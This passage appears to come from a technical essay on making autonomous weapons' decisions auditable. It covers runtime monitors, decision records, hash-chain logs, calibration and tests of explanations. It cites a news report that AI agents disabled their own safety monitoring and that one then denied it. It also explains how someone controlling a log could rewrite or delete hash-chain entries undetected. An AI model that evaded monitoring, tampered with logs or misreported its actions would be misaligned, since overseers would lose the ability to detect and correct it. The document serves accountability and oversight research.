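Aircraft engineers have developed a different kind of supervisor, called runtime assurance. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating safety-critical engineering and operations, traces it to the Simplex architecture that Lui Sha described in 2001. A capable but not fully verified controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks its behaviour. When the aircraft approaches the edge of its safe range, the system switches to a simpler, verified controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this limits a learned controller's authority without making the controller verifiable.

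A reviewer could learn from the monitor's log which limit the aircraft approached, when, and which controller was in command. These facts mostly concern safe flight. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrated on matters such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It adds checks on whether a command would still let the vehicle finish its mission and keep out of restricted regions. Neither kind of check covers whether a target is lawful, so a runtime assurance log could show that an aircraft kept a safe distance from its wingman without recording why it attacked a truck.

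Hivemind, the US company Shield AI's software for flying uncrewed aircraft, uses several independent monitors to keep the AI within set limits. The monitors follow ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for runtime assurance. Gerald Mako, who describes them in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), believes that their logs give lawyers the traceability they need for a weapons review. That is plausible for the limits, but a lawyer would also want to know how the software classifies targets, which a log of safety limits may not show. In the system Mako describes, the AI proposes actions but cannot authorise lethal force by itself, so the system is semi-autonomous by the US definition.

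Monitors can be wrong too. *GURU* cites experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every copy. If every governor in a fleet has the same mistaken rule, comparing the records of different aircraft will not expose it.

### The US Air Force's reference architecture

Hivemind is one of several competing software products for flying the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany the US Air Force's crewed fighters. The Air Force created the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface standard, so that it could change suppliers. The Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) divides the software into flight autonomy, which comes from the aircraft's manufacturer and does the basic flying, and mission autonomy, which handles tactics and the mission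 and may come from another company.

In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that it had validated the A-GRA standard and integrated it across platforms from several vendors (*Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, 2026). Software from Collins was flying on a General Atomics aircraft, and Hivemind was on one built by Anduril. "Validated" here means that the interface works with different aircraft and suppliers, not that anyone tested the software's choice of targets or its compliance with the law.

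The U.S. Air Force has since announced production contracts for mission software with six companies, all of which must comply with A-GRA continuously (*Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. In July it reported a live-fire test in the program, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, and published the A-GRA standard openly.

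The Air Force says it wants competition and fast updates. Its February announcement does not mention audit, and Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official overview of this "universal interface standard", includes no requirement to keep logs. However, the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), also by Mako, notes that the modular approach produces records of simulations, tests on real hardware and live flights. These records can help with a weapons review, but an investigator needs data from the flight on which the strike happened.

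Such an investigator could inspect whatever crosses the interface, provided that someone records it. Because the government owns the format, the investigator should not need the supplier's help to decode the messages. But the processing that turns sensor data into a command stays inside the supplier's module. The Air Force's slides list a "black-box subsystem" inside an open government architecture as one option for building a system. An older Air Force standard, now part of a sister architecture to A-GRA, has the same limit. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Open Mission Systems (OMS) in a Nutshell* explains that the standard covers the data exchanged between components and is "not an implementation specification". Mako warns that proprietary algorithms restrict how thoroughly the government can examine the software.

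How much a reviewer can see depends on what the messages must contain. If a module sends only "engage track 14", the label, score and threshold behind that decision stay hidden. If the interface requires the message to include all three, a recorder at the boundary captures them without access to the module's internals. A government-supplied governor on the government's side of the interface could then check them too.

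Interchangeable modules also give investigators a new way to test a decision, because they could feed the recorded inputs from a strike into another company's software. If both products propose the attack, the inputs deserve a closer look, and if only one does, that product may be at fault. The result would not be conclusive, since the two companies may have trained their classifiers on similar images and share the same mistake.

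The investigator has to know which software was in control at the moment of the strike. In February 2026 an Anduril aircraft switched in flight from Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice software. Mako reports that in April a Northrop Grumman test aircraft used software from three companies during a three-hour flight. One version number for the whole flight would not be enough in such cases. Responsibility is also divided. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, the aircraft manufacturer integrates mission software written by another company, so a fault where the software meets the aircraft could belong to either company.

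Frequent software updates also make the reasons for a decision to fire harder to expose. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* promises rapid changes to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". Engineers may not need to recheck whether the aircraft is safe to fly after such an update, but the changed mission software is what matters most to a lawyer.

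### Recent governors that log every decision

Several governor designs from 2026 record permissions as well as refusals. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) place a separate layer between a robot's planning software and its actuators. An admission step decides whether a requested capability may run at all. A policy check then allows, modifies or denies the request, or refers it to a person. The layer monitors the robot after the action starts and leaves an audit trail.

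Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both steps. The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands from nowhere else, which the builders of a real weapon would have to ensure. The researchers tested the design only in simulation, where they collected 240,000 decision logs across six methods. Their layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Even if every request is checked and logged, some of the logged verdicts can be wrong.

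The monitor was less reliable once an action had begun, detecting 61.3% of violations. If it has a chance s of detecting a violation at each check, and the checks are independent, its chance of detecting the violation within k checks is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s = 0.6, this gives 84% after two checks and about 94% after three. But if fog blocks the camera's view, every check fails for the same reason and further checks don't help. A log without alarms is therefore only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

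*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that governs software agents in a business setting. For each decision, the system stores the intended action, the rules the agent retrieved, the agent's reasoning and the verdict. For example, when an agent asks for a store's sales data, the trace lists three rules and shows that the request was permitted because the agent will only read the data. Permitted actions leave as full a trace as refused ones, which fills the main gap in the 2009 governor's messages. However, the agent produces the reasoning itself, so a reviewer can't assume that the reasoning matches what caused the decision.

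*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a battlefield system, based on a language model, that gives each rule of engagement an identifier and a priority so that a log entry can include the exact rule. Rule ROE-01 forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. The identifier makes the rule easy to trace, but the assertion "hostile intent confirmed" would be even more opaque than "target discriminated", because no sensor measures intent.

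*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold et al., 2026) offers a way to record the margin that an assertion omits. Its supervisory filter, which needs no access to the workings of the software it corrects, gives each norm a number φ. The norm is satisfied if φ is zero or more, and a negative value measures how badly the action violates it. If a designer set φ = λ − τ, a log of φ would distinguish a target that barely passed (0.001) from one that passed easily (0.14). The paper also combines the violations into one weighted sum. A log of only that sum would not show which norm the action broke, so a reviewer would need the separate values. The filter makes the smallest correction that restores acceptable behaviour, which suits steering better than firing, because a decision to fire can't be corrected by a small amount.

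Few of these designs deal with weapons directly. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that a legal officer review the clauses that encode the rules of engagement. It leaves lethal weapons to a later paper, though, and its worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) comes closer, with a design that turns model outputs into recommendations, passes them through constraint checks and human review, and calls for full logs. But the paper withholds the design's internal mechanisms as trade secrets, so a reader cannot judge how the checks work.

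*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) still lists the evidence needed to audit such decisions as an open research question. Part of that question is what a governor should do when it cannot write to its log. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), a logging failure never affects the verdict, so an action can go ahead without leaving a record. That is reasonable for most office software. A weapon could refuse to fire whenever its log fails, but then a full disk would disable a ship's missile defence. Refusing seems the better default for a weapon that searches for targets over land, where waiting usually does less harm and a mistake may kill civilians.

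## What must be recorded, and how can the record be trusted?

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) added that the box should record the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, so that an investigator could "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is plausible when the fault is a badly written rule, but too optimistic when the fault is a wrong label, because the governor receives the label ready-made.

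### The 2022 draft standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people, not for weapons. The box holds one record that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it, and one index record. The rest contain robot data, such as wheel positions, camera frames, typed commands and decisions. When the memory is full, each new data record overwrites the oldest one. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so recording cannot affect how the robot behaves.

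A weapon would need a stricter standard. In the draft, every field for robot data is optional except the record's size, times and checksum, so a record can omit the robot's decision and the reason for it. The suggested interval between camera images is ten seconds, and an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second travels half a kilometre in that time. The robot's version number is also optional. Because the box has only one identifying record, a reviewer could not tell which version was running when the robot wrote its older data, unless the manufacturer had added a field for it.

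In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe testing such a box in a staged accident. A volunteer played a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton on his arms. The box recorded 12 values a second and sent them to a laptop. Two more volunteers, who had not seen the script, investigated the accident.

The investigators had two incidents involving the exoskeleton to explain. In the first, a co-worker fell during a scuffle and accused the wearer of pushing him. The data showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault that day had lost the readings from the muscle sensors, so the investigators could not be confident about what had happened. In the second, the wearer dropped a container on his own face. All the recorded values had fallen to zero at that moment, and the investigators correctly concluded that the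 exoskeleton had lost power. Temperature, position and torque are unlikely to reach zero together for any other reason. A single zero could have been either a real measurement or a missing one, so a weapon's recorder needs a separate code for "no reading".

### The fields of a decision record

A decision record stores the inputs, settings, rule results, approvals and output of one decision. The table lists the fields that would help answer each of the six review questions. The examples come from version four of the ambulance strike, in which an officer overrode the governor's hold.

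| Review question | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What did the sensors pick up? | Reference to the stored images and signals, position, any gaps | Camera 2, frames 48,210 to 48,390, no gaps |
| What did the software infer? | Detections, labels with scores, track number | Track 14: military vehicle 0.93, ambulance 0.05 |
| Which rules and settings applied? | Software and model versions, loaded threshold, map version, result of every rule | Version 4.1, threshold 0.85, protected-site rule: hold |
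| Who approved? | Name, time, reason, contents of the screen | Officer's name, override at 14:02:09 |
| What did the weapon do? | Proposal, verdict, command and release as separate entries | Engage track 14, hold, override, release at 14:02:11 |
| What was really there? | Link to findings from outside the weapon | Wreckage of an ambulance |

Every entry also needs a time from a synchronised clock. A cheap quartz clock can drift by about 20 parts in a million, or 72 milliseconds an hour. After ten hours without a satellite time signal, the camera's clock could differ from the governor's by 0.7 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second moves more than ten metres in that time, so a reviewer who matched entries by time might pair a verdict with the wrong vehicle.

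A sequence number preserves the order of records when their times are wrong. In the 2022 draft's sample log, for example, a "Run" command is timestamped 11 seconds earlier than the record before it, probably because of a typing error, and only the record number shows where the command belongs.

The record should also include refusals. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a design for authorising the actions of AI systems, recommends keeping rejected and escalated attempts because they show what the system refused and why. If a governor blocked forty proposals in one week to strike ambulances, engineers could use the record to find the fault in the classifier before anyone died.

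By default, developers do not record the information auditors need. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source projects that showed some concern for responsible AI and found that even these did not log the measures an audit would require, including those that help explain a model's output. This is not direct evidence about weapons, but it suggests that a military should specify in the contract which fields it wants logged.

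### The fragmented trace problem

A reviewer may be unable to join the fields together even if each is recorded somewhere. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this the fragmented trace problem. In a typical business system, one tool logs the model's output, another the rules, and a third the health of the computers. Governance standards prescribe what a company should keep, but not in what format. For a weapon, the classifier's scores might be in the manufacturer's file, the threshold in a mission-planning computer, and the override in a command post's log. If one file refers to "track 14" and another to "vehicle at the crossroads", the reviewer has to guess whether they are the same object.

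A US military prototype for space operations had a similar problem. It assesses whether objects in orbit are hostile and recommends responses, so it is decision-support software, although MITRE's *Breakthroughs in Trusted Space Data* (2025) describes it as an anti-satellite battle management system. Its seven subsystems use algorithms from many suppliers, yet the operator sees only the final recommendation (Pratti, Bagchi and Latif, *Data and Decision Traceability for SDA TAP Lab's Prototype Battle Management System*, 2025).

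Their remedy is to send everything over a shared message bus. Each message has its own identity number and a list of its "parents", the messages that supplied its inputs. In a weapon built this way, a reviewer could start at the command to fire and follow the parents back through the verdict, the proposal and the track to the original frames. Pratti and colleagues, who work for the company building the tracing system, illustrate it by tracing a newly discovered object back to the break-up of a satellite, but they had not yet connected all the algorithms to the bus. One algorithm that communicates outside the bus is enough to break the trail. A later paper, *Towards an AI-enabled Space Battle Management System* (Latif, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025), reports that current systems of this type often still lack a way to audit decisions.

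Solozobov proposes a single record for each decision, with six groups of fields covering the inputs, the logic, the connections to other systems, the quality of the decision, any human override, and the time. Solozobov compared more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all six.

Two of the schema's rules would suit a weapon well. The first is that anyone who overrides an automated decision must record an identifier and a reason. The second is that once the system has sealed a record, later information goes into a new record linked to the old one. A later finding that the target was an ambulance therefore could not replace the label that the weapon acted on.

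The schema has three levels of detail, and the lowest, lightweight, would be useless for most strikes. A lightweight record must contain ten fields, including the time, the final output and whether a person overrode the decision, but it need not contain the score, threshold or rule results. These records for the first three ambulance versions would therefore be identical except for their times and identity numbers. Solozobov recommends the full level for high-stakes decisions, and every proposal to use force is one.

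Fatmi (2026) offers a test of whether a record is complete in *Faramesh*, a control layer for software agents. The record must let a reviewer re-evaluate the authorisation, getting the same result from the same inputs, and check that nobody has altered the decision or its place in the sequence. The reviewer must be able to do both without access to the agent's reasoning or to the systems that carried out the action. This test is narrower than the sufficiency test described earlier because it applies only to the governor's decision.

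Faramesh keeps its records small by storing hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file or message. Even a tiny change to the original gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the original. Each record contains a hash of the proposed action and a hash of the system's state, along with the policy version, the decision and the time. To replay a decision, a reviewer also needs the original action, rules and state, so someone has to keep them, although Fatmi writes that replay needs no data beyond the record. The log leaves out execution, so it could show that the governor permitted a strike but not whether the weapon fired.

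### How much to store

Decision records take up little space. At 20 records a second and 2 kB each, an hour of records takes up 20 × 2 kB × 3,600 = 144 MB. Solozobov estimates that a full record could reach 20 kB, which would raise the hourly total to 1.44 GB.

An uncompressed colour video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes 6.2 MB at 3 bytes per pixel. At 30 frames a second, one camera produces about 187 MB a second, or 672 GB an hour, more than 4,600 times as much as the 2 kB records.

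Ordinary video compression can reduce this to a few gigabytes, but it discards detail, so the classifier may return a different score on the compressed frames than it did in flight. A compromise is to also store an exact copy of the small region around each tracked object. A region of 200 by 200 pixels takes 120 kB, so 20 a second come to 8.6 GB an hour. An investigator could then rerun the classifier on the same pixels and use the compressed video to see the surroundings, such as an aid post beside the vehicle.

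Designers can also limit full recording to certain trigger events. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes proposed UN provisions for event data recorders, which collect information about how an automated vehicle behaves in a crash. A weapon could hold the last 30 seconds of raw video (5.6 GB) in a loop and save it whenever the decision component proposes an attack.

This would capture the moments before most strikes, but it would miss several kinds of error:

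- The software may have attached the track to the wrong vehicle four minutes before the proposal, so the loop has already overwritten the evidence.
- The classifier may have failed to detect a bus full of people near the target. A missed object triggers nothing.
- A trigger that responds to low confidence would not react to the ambulance in version two, which scored 0.93.

A continuous log of decision records would cover part of the first gap. For the second, the weapon could save full frames at random times, whatever the software detected. Keeping one frame in a hundred would take 6.7 GB an hour. Engineers could use this sample to estimate how often the classifier misses a bus, though it would probably not include the frames an investigator wanted.

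### Three entries in a hash chain

A stored record is useful as evidence only if a reviewer can tell whether someone has changed it. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each hash depends on the current entry and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. For version four of the ambulance strike, the log might have three entries:

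1. r(1) is "propose: engage track 14", and h(1) = H(h(0), r(1)).
2. r(2) is "governor: hold, protected site", and h(2) = H(h(1), r(2)).
3. r(3) is "override by officer, weapon released", and h(3) = H(h(2), r(3)).

Suppose someone later changes r(2) to "governor: clear". A reviewer who recomputes H(h(1), r(2)) gets a value different from the stored h(2), which exposes the change. If the forger has also replaced h(2), the mismatch appears at h(3) instead.

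However, a forger who controls the whole file can recompute h(2) and h(3) as well, making the chain consistent. The reviewer can detect this only by comparing the new h(3) with a copy of the original that someone else holds. The forger could also delete r(3) and h(3), leaving a valid chain of two entries with no sign of the override. A copy of h(3) held elsewhere would also reveal this deletion.

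*Bounded Loops* (2026), which records the work of software agents in a hash chain, warns that readers tend to assume a chain gives more protection than it does. Each entry in its chain contains a hash of the one before, so no later hash protects the last entry. That entry holds the final verdict, which makes it "the single most attractive target in the file". In a weapon's log, the last entry before impact may be the command to fire.

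Keeping a hash elsewhere takes very little bandwidth. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes, so a weapon that transmitted one hash every ten seconds would use about 26 bits a second. Computing the chain should not be a problem either, because each hash takes less than a millisecond. Solozobov estimates that a hash chain could handle only 3 to 13 full records a second, which would be too slow for a weapon that writes 20, but describes this figure as a conservative lower bound. It is based on the time Faramesh takes to process a whole decision.

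A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system logged every event. If the system never logs an event, there is no gap in the hashes or sequence numbers to reveal the omission.

An independent recorder reduces the need to rely on a system's components to decide what to report. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a robotic black box with its own power supply that records the data passing between components in a standard format. It still misses any data that stays inside a component. A system's own account cannot replace this record, because the software that failed may also produce a false account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied it.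 Physical evidence can also show that a log is incomplete, for example when an aircraft returns with two fewer missiles but its log contains only one release.

The recorder's independence conflicts slightly with requiring a weapon to refuse to fire when its log fails. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* supports that requirement, since it treats missing evidence as a failure of authorisation. But Winfield and colleagues want a black box that cannot affect the robot at all. A reasonable exception would be a single signal from the recorder to the governor, confirming that it has stored the last entry. Engineers would have to ensure that the connection could carry nothing else.

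### Destruction, jamming and capture

A munition that explodes on its target is likely to destroy any recorder it carries, whereas air crash investigators can usually expect to recover the recorder from the wreckage.

Much of the evidence exists before launch, though. The military can keep a copy on the ground of the software, the loaded threshold, the map, the rules and the names of the people who approved the mission. Investigators could then answer the third review question almost completely and the fourth in part, even if the munition transmitted nothing. The scores, the rule results and the last images exist only in flight, so the munition has to transmit them before impact. To see what happened after impact, investigators need another aircraft, a satellite or someone on the ground.

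Transmission depends on a radio link that an enemy may jam. On a poor link of 9,600 bits a second, an hour's decision records (144 MB) would take more than 33 hours to send, while one 2 kB record takes less than two seconds. The weapon therefore needs to send data in a fixed order of priority. The latest hash could go first, then the record of any proposal to fire, then a small image of the target. An aircraft that returns can deliver the rest after landing. If it is lost, reviewers will have only the hash and the few records that got through, and they can't reconstruct the log from the hash.

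Faramesh denies or defers an action when it cannot reach the component that authorises actions. A weapon with its governor and recorder on board does not need to do this when its link is jammed, because it can still check and store each decision. But a long loss of contact weakens the evidence, because anyone who controls the recorder could rewrite the entries made since the last hash that reached the base, and the reviewer would have nothing to compare them with.

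An enemy who captures the weapon may try to read or forge its log. The recorder can guard against reading by encrypting each entry with a public key while the matching private key stays at the base, so the captured device contains no key that can decrypt its records. Solozobov describes an older scheme by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey that guards against forgery by changing the log's keys as it grows. Someone who seizes the recorder cannot alter the earlier entries without detection, but can still delete them or add false ones. If an enemy published a log from a captured weapon, reviewers would need to know when the weapon was captured and trust only the entries from before then.

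The interface auditors use to read the records creates another risk. An adversary who gained access could learn what the system detects and where it is weak, and might also change its settings if the interface accepted commands. Designers should make the interface read-only, restrict who can use it, and test its security as carefully as the weapon's. Restricting access can also keep out legitimate reviewers, which raises questions of secrecy and ownership.

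### Updates and replay

A unit might load a new map in the morning, change a threshold at noon and install a new classifier overnight, so reviewers may struggle to establish which configuration was in use at a given time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a similar difficulty at a hypothetical bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. Reviewers need to know which version the customer used, whether engineers had applied any emergency fixes and who authorised them. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails.

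A weapon's recorder could store a hash of every software file, map and settings file at take-off, and again after any change in flight. The hashes identify the files but do not preserve them. If the manufacturer deletes version 4.1 of the software, an investigator can prove that the weapon used it but cannot run it. The military therefore has to archive each version, along with a computer of the type that ran it.

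Even with the right version and inputs, a replay may not match the original decision. A neural network computes a score by adding many values, and because computers round, the order of addition can change the total. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Processors that work in parallel may add the values in a different order each time. The effect on a score is normally tiny, but if the threshold is 0.85, a change from 0.8501 to 0.8499 reverses the result.

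The record should also state which frames the classifier used. A busy computer in flight may have skipped every third frame, while a faster one in a laboratory processes them all and produces a different track.

An investigator can avoid much of this by replaying only the part of the system that enforces the rules. Faramesh works this way. When Fatmi repeated a test 10,000 times, the same request always produced the same hash.

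The classifier needs a different kind of test. An investigator can run it 1,000 times on the stored images and compare the results with the recorded score. If the recorded score is 0.93 and the reruns all fall between 0.929 and 0.931, the version and images are probably right. If the reruns cluster around 0.71, the version, settings, images or recorded score must be wrong, and the investigator should find out which before drawing any conclusion about the strike.

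## Does the recorded data show what caused the decision?

Suppose reruns have confirmed the score of 0.93 in version two of the ambulance strike, and the hash chain is intact. A reviewer might then write that the weapon fired because its software recognised a military vehicle. That sentence combines three claims:

- Accuracy: the log contains the value that the software computed.
- Influence: the value affected the action, so a different value could have led to a different action.
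- Meaning: the value is the reason that a person reading the log would take it for.

A log can be inaccurate even if nobody has tampered with it, for example when a faulty logging program pairs each score with the wrong frame.

A recorded value may be accurate but have had no influence on the decision. For example, an end-to-end model can output a label that it did not use to choose its action.

A recorded value that influences a decision may still not mean what it appears to mean. In a weapon with separate components, the decision component acts on the label given to an object. But if most of the military vehicles in the training photographs stood on sand, the label "military vehicle" may depend more on the sand than on the vehicle. The log would accurately record the label that led to the strike, but a reviewer would be wrong to conclude that the weapon fired because it recognised a military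 vehicle.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a detector meant to separate genuine product-review photographs from AI-generated ones. The detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on images held back for testing, but the genuine photographs were all in one file format and the generated ones in another. When the researchers converted the generated test images to the format of the genuine ones, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had mostly learned to recognise the file format. A military that photographs launchers with one camera and civilian lorries with another could similarly train a weapon to tell them apart by the camera used.

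### What a label and a score leave out

An image classifier passes the pixel values through many layers of weighted sums to produce one number for each category, which a final formula turns into a score. A color image region of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 values. The log entry reduces them to a label and a score, so very different images can produce the same entry.

A toy classifier with two features shows how. Let a measure how much the vehicle's load looks like a launch tube, and b how sandy the ground is:

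z = 2a + 2b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A launcher on a paved road might have a = 1.3 and b = 0, while an ambulance on sand might have a = 0 and b = 1.3. In both cases z is 2.6 and the score is 0.93. A record of only the label and score therefore fails the sufficiency test for the question "which features produced this?" Real networks are harder to interpret because they have millions of weights and their features have no names.

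### What a score of 0.9 promises

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the cases it scores 0.9, about 90% should be right. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, write the condition as

P(Y_k = 1 | S = s) = s_k for every category k

where S is the list of scores and Y_k is 1 if category k is the correct one.

Engineers measure how far a detector falls short of this by sorting its detections into bins with similar scores. They compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that were right, then average the differences, weighted by the number of detections in each bin. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 bins to do this for vehicle sensors. For example, suppose there are two bins. The first has 600 detections with an average score of 0.95, and 570 of them are right. The second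 has 400 detections with an average score of 0.80, and 280 of them are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

Calibration is a property of groups of cases. If the classifier is calibrated, about seven in every hundred labels with a score of 0.93 are wrong, but this does not explain why it mislabelled the ambulance.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.90 to both clear views, where 98% of its labels are correct, and partly hidden vehicles, where 58% are correct. If 80% of these pictures in the training data are clear views, the overall share of correct labels is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90, which matches the score. In a town, where walls and trees hide more vehicles, clear views might make up only 30%. The share of correct labels then falls to 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.70, although the same software still gives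 a score of 0.90.

Dong and colleagues prove that such a change does not always matter. If identifications from both kinds of picture had been right 90% of the time, a different mixture would have made no difference. Unfamiliar conditions are therefore a reason to doubt a score but do not prove it wrong. The proof assumes that a given picture is as likely to show the same thing as before. An enemy who puts out plywood launchers breaks this assumption, because what looks like a launcher in a picture is now often a decoy.

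The effect can be large. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. Its calibration error was 0.032 on a familiar robot arm and 0.148 in unfamiliar settings, where its scores were often too low. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors, scores in new conditions can be too high or too low, and the error can vary with the class and size of the object. An investigator therefore can't correct a recorded score by subtracting a fixed amount for fog.

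Beemelmanns and colleagues explain that the standard corrections fail in new conditions because they adjust every input in the same way. Their method measures how closely each detected object resembles those the detector found correctly in training, and adjusts the confidence score accordingly. It outperformed the standard corrections in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. A weapon could log this resemblance beside the confidence score, so that a reviewer could see whether the 0.93 came from an unusual scene.

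Better confidence scores do not restore a detector's performance, though. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. It also notes that a threshold tuned on familiar data does not guarantee any particular rate of missed objects on other data.

Checking calibration takes many cases. Testers need about 384 labels scored 0.90, all from the relevant conditions, to establish that such labels are right 90% of the time, to within three percentage points at 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384). They also need to know what each vehicle was, which a military at war may never learn for most of the vehicles it films.

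### Heat maps and how researchers test them

Investigators usually try to show which part of an image produced a label by making a heat map. One method computes |∂F/∂x| for each pixel, where F is the network's output for the category and x is the pixel's value. The result is large if a small change to the pixel would change the output a lot. Grad-CAM does something similar with a coarser grid of features from deep in the network. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how far the score drops. The weapon does not have to store these maps, because an investigator can make them later from the archived classifier and the original frame.

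*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that explains the network should change as this happens. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. A reviewer might find such a map convincing if it neatly outlined the ambulance, but it would outline the ambulance whatever the classifier had based its decision on.

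*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing this check necessary but not sufficient for a method to count as an explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the check. *READ* (2026) tested heat maps for video and found that randomising the weights substantially changed the maps from every method.

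*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight vision networks, using 1,000 images. The methods that did best on one network were often not the best on another. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. For six of the methods, the researchers also measured how much of each map fell on the object. No method averaged more than 0.60 on any network, compared with 0.18 for a random map. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that bigger networks do not reliably produce better explanations.

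If the classifier relied on the sand in the background, a correct map would highlight the sand. A better test of a map is to delete the highlighted region and measure the change in the classifier's score, because the result depends on what the classifier responds to and not on what people expect it to use. One standard metric based on this idea gave Nishankar and colleagues little information, because the averages all lay between −0.072 and 0.085 and did not separate good methods from bad.

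Kuturin and colleagues used a stricter test. Deleting the region that a heat map highlights has to change the detector's score more than deleting a region chosen without the detector, for instance at random or from the centre of the image. On one of their detectors, no map did better than a random one. That detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs genuine, so there was little reaction to explain. On a better detector, 12 of 17 maps passed the test on edited photographs and eight passed it on fully generated ones. They do not treat even the maps that passed as proven explanations. A heat map in an investigation file should at least come with the result of such a test on the same classifier.

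### Changing an intermediate value

As with the loaded threshold, an investigator can test a label's influence by replaying the decision with only the label changed. In the ambulance case, the investigator would replace "military vehicle" with "ambulance", rerun every step after the classifier and see whether the software still proposes the strike.

The proposed action is g(m, x), where m is the label and x is everything else that can affect the action. If replacing m with a different label m′ while holding x fixed changes the action, so that g(m′, x) differs from g(m, x), the label had influence on this occasion. In an end-to-end model that produces a label alongside the action, x includes image features that affect the action without going through the label. If the action stays the same when the label is changed, the label was probably a by-product.

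Researchers use a similar method, called activation patching, inside a neural network. They could run the network on the ambulance it mislabelled and on one it labelled correctly, then copy one layer's internal numbers from the correct run into the incorrect one. If the label changes to "ambulance", the error depends on something in that layer's numbers.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses several limits of these methods. One is that networks often have more than one route to the same output, and when researchers block one, another can take over. For example, suppose a weapon proposes a strike if either its camera or its radar indicates a military vehicle, and both do. Changing either result alone leaves the proposal in place, so a careless investigator might conclude that neither mattered. Investigators can avoid this mistake by changing values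 together as well as one at a time, but ten values can be changed in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations.

Altering a value can also make the original value seem influential when it had little effect. The altered value may put the software in a state that never occurs in normal use, such as the label "ambulance" with the radar signature of a tank, and the output might change because the combination is strange. Using values copied from another real run reduces this risk but does not remove it.

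### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a record of these steps can look like an explanation. A log might contain the sentence "The vehicle is in a military convoy and carries no medical markings, so it is a valid target." The log can record this text accurately even if the text did not influence the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between information from the prompt that reaches the answer through the written reasoning and information that reaches it directly.

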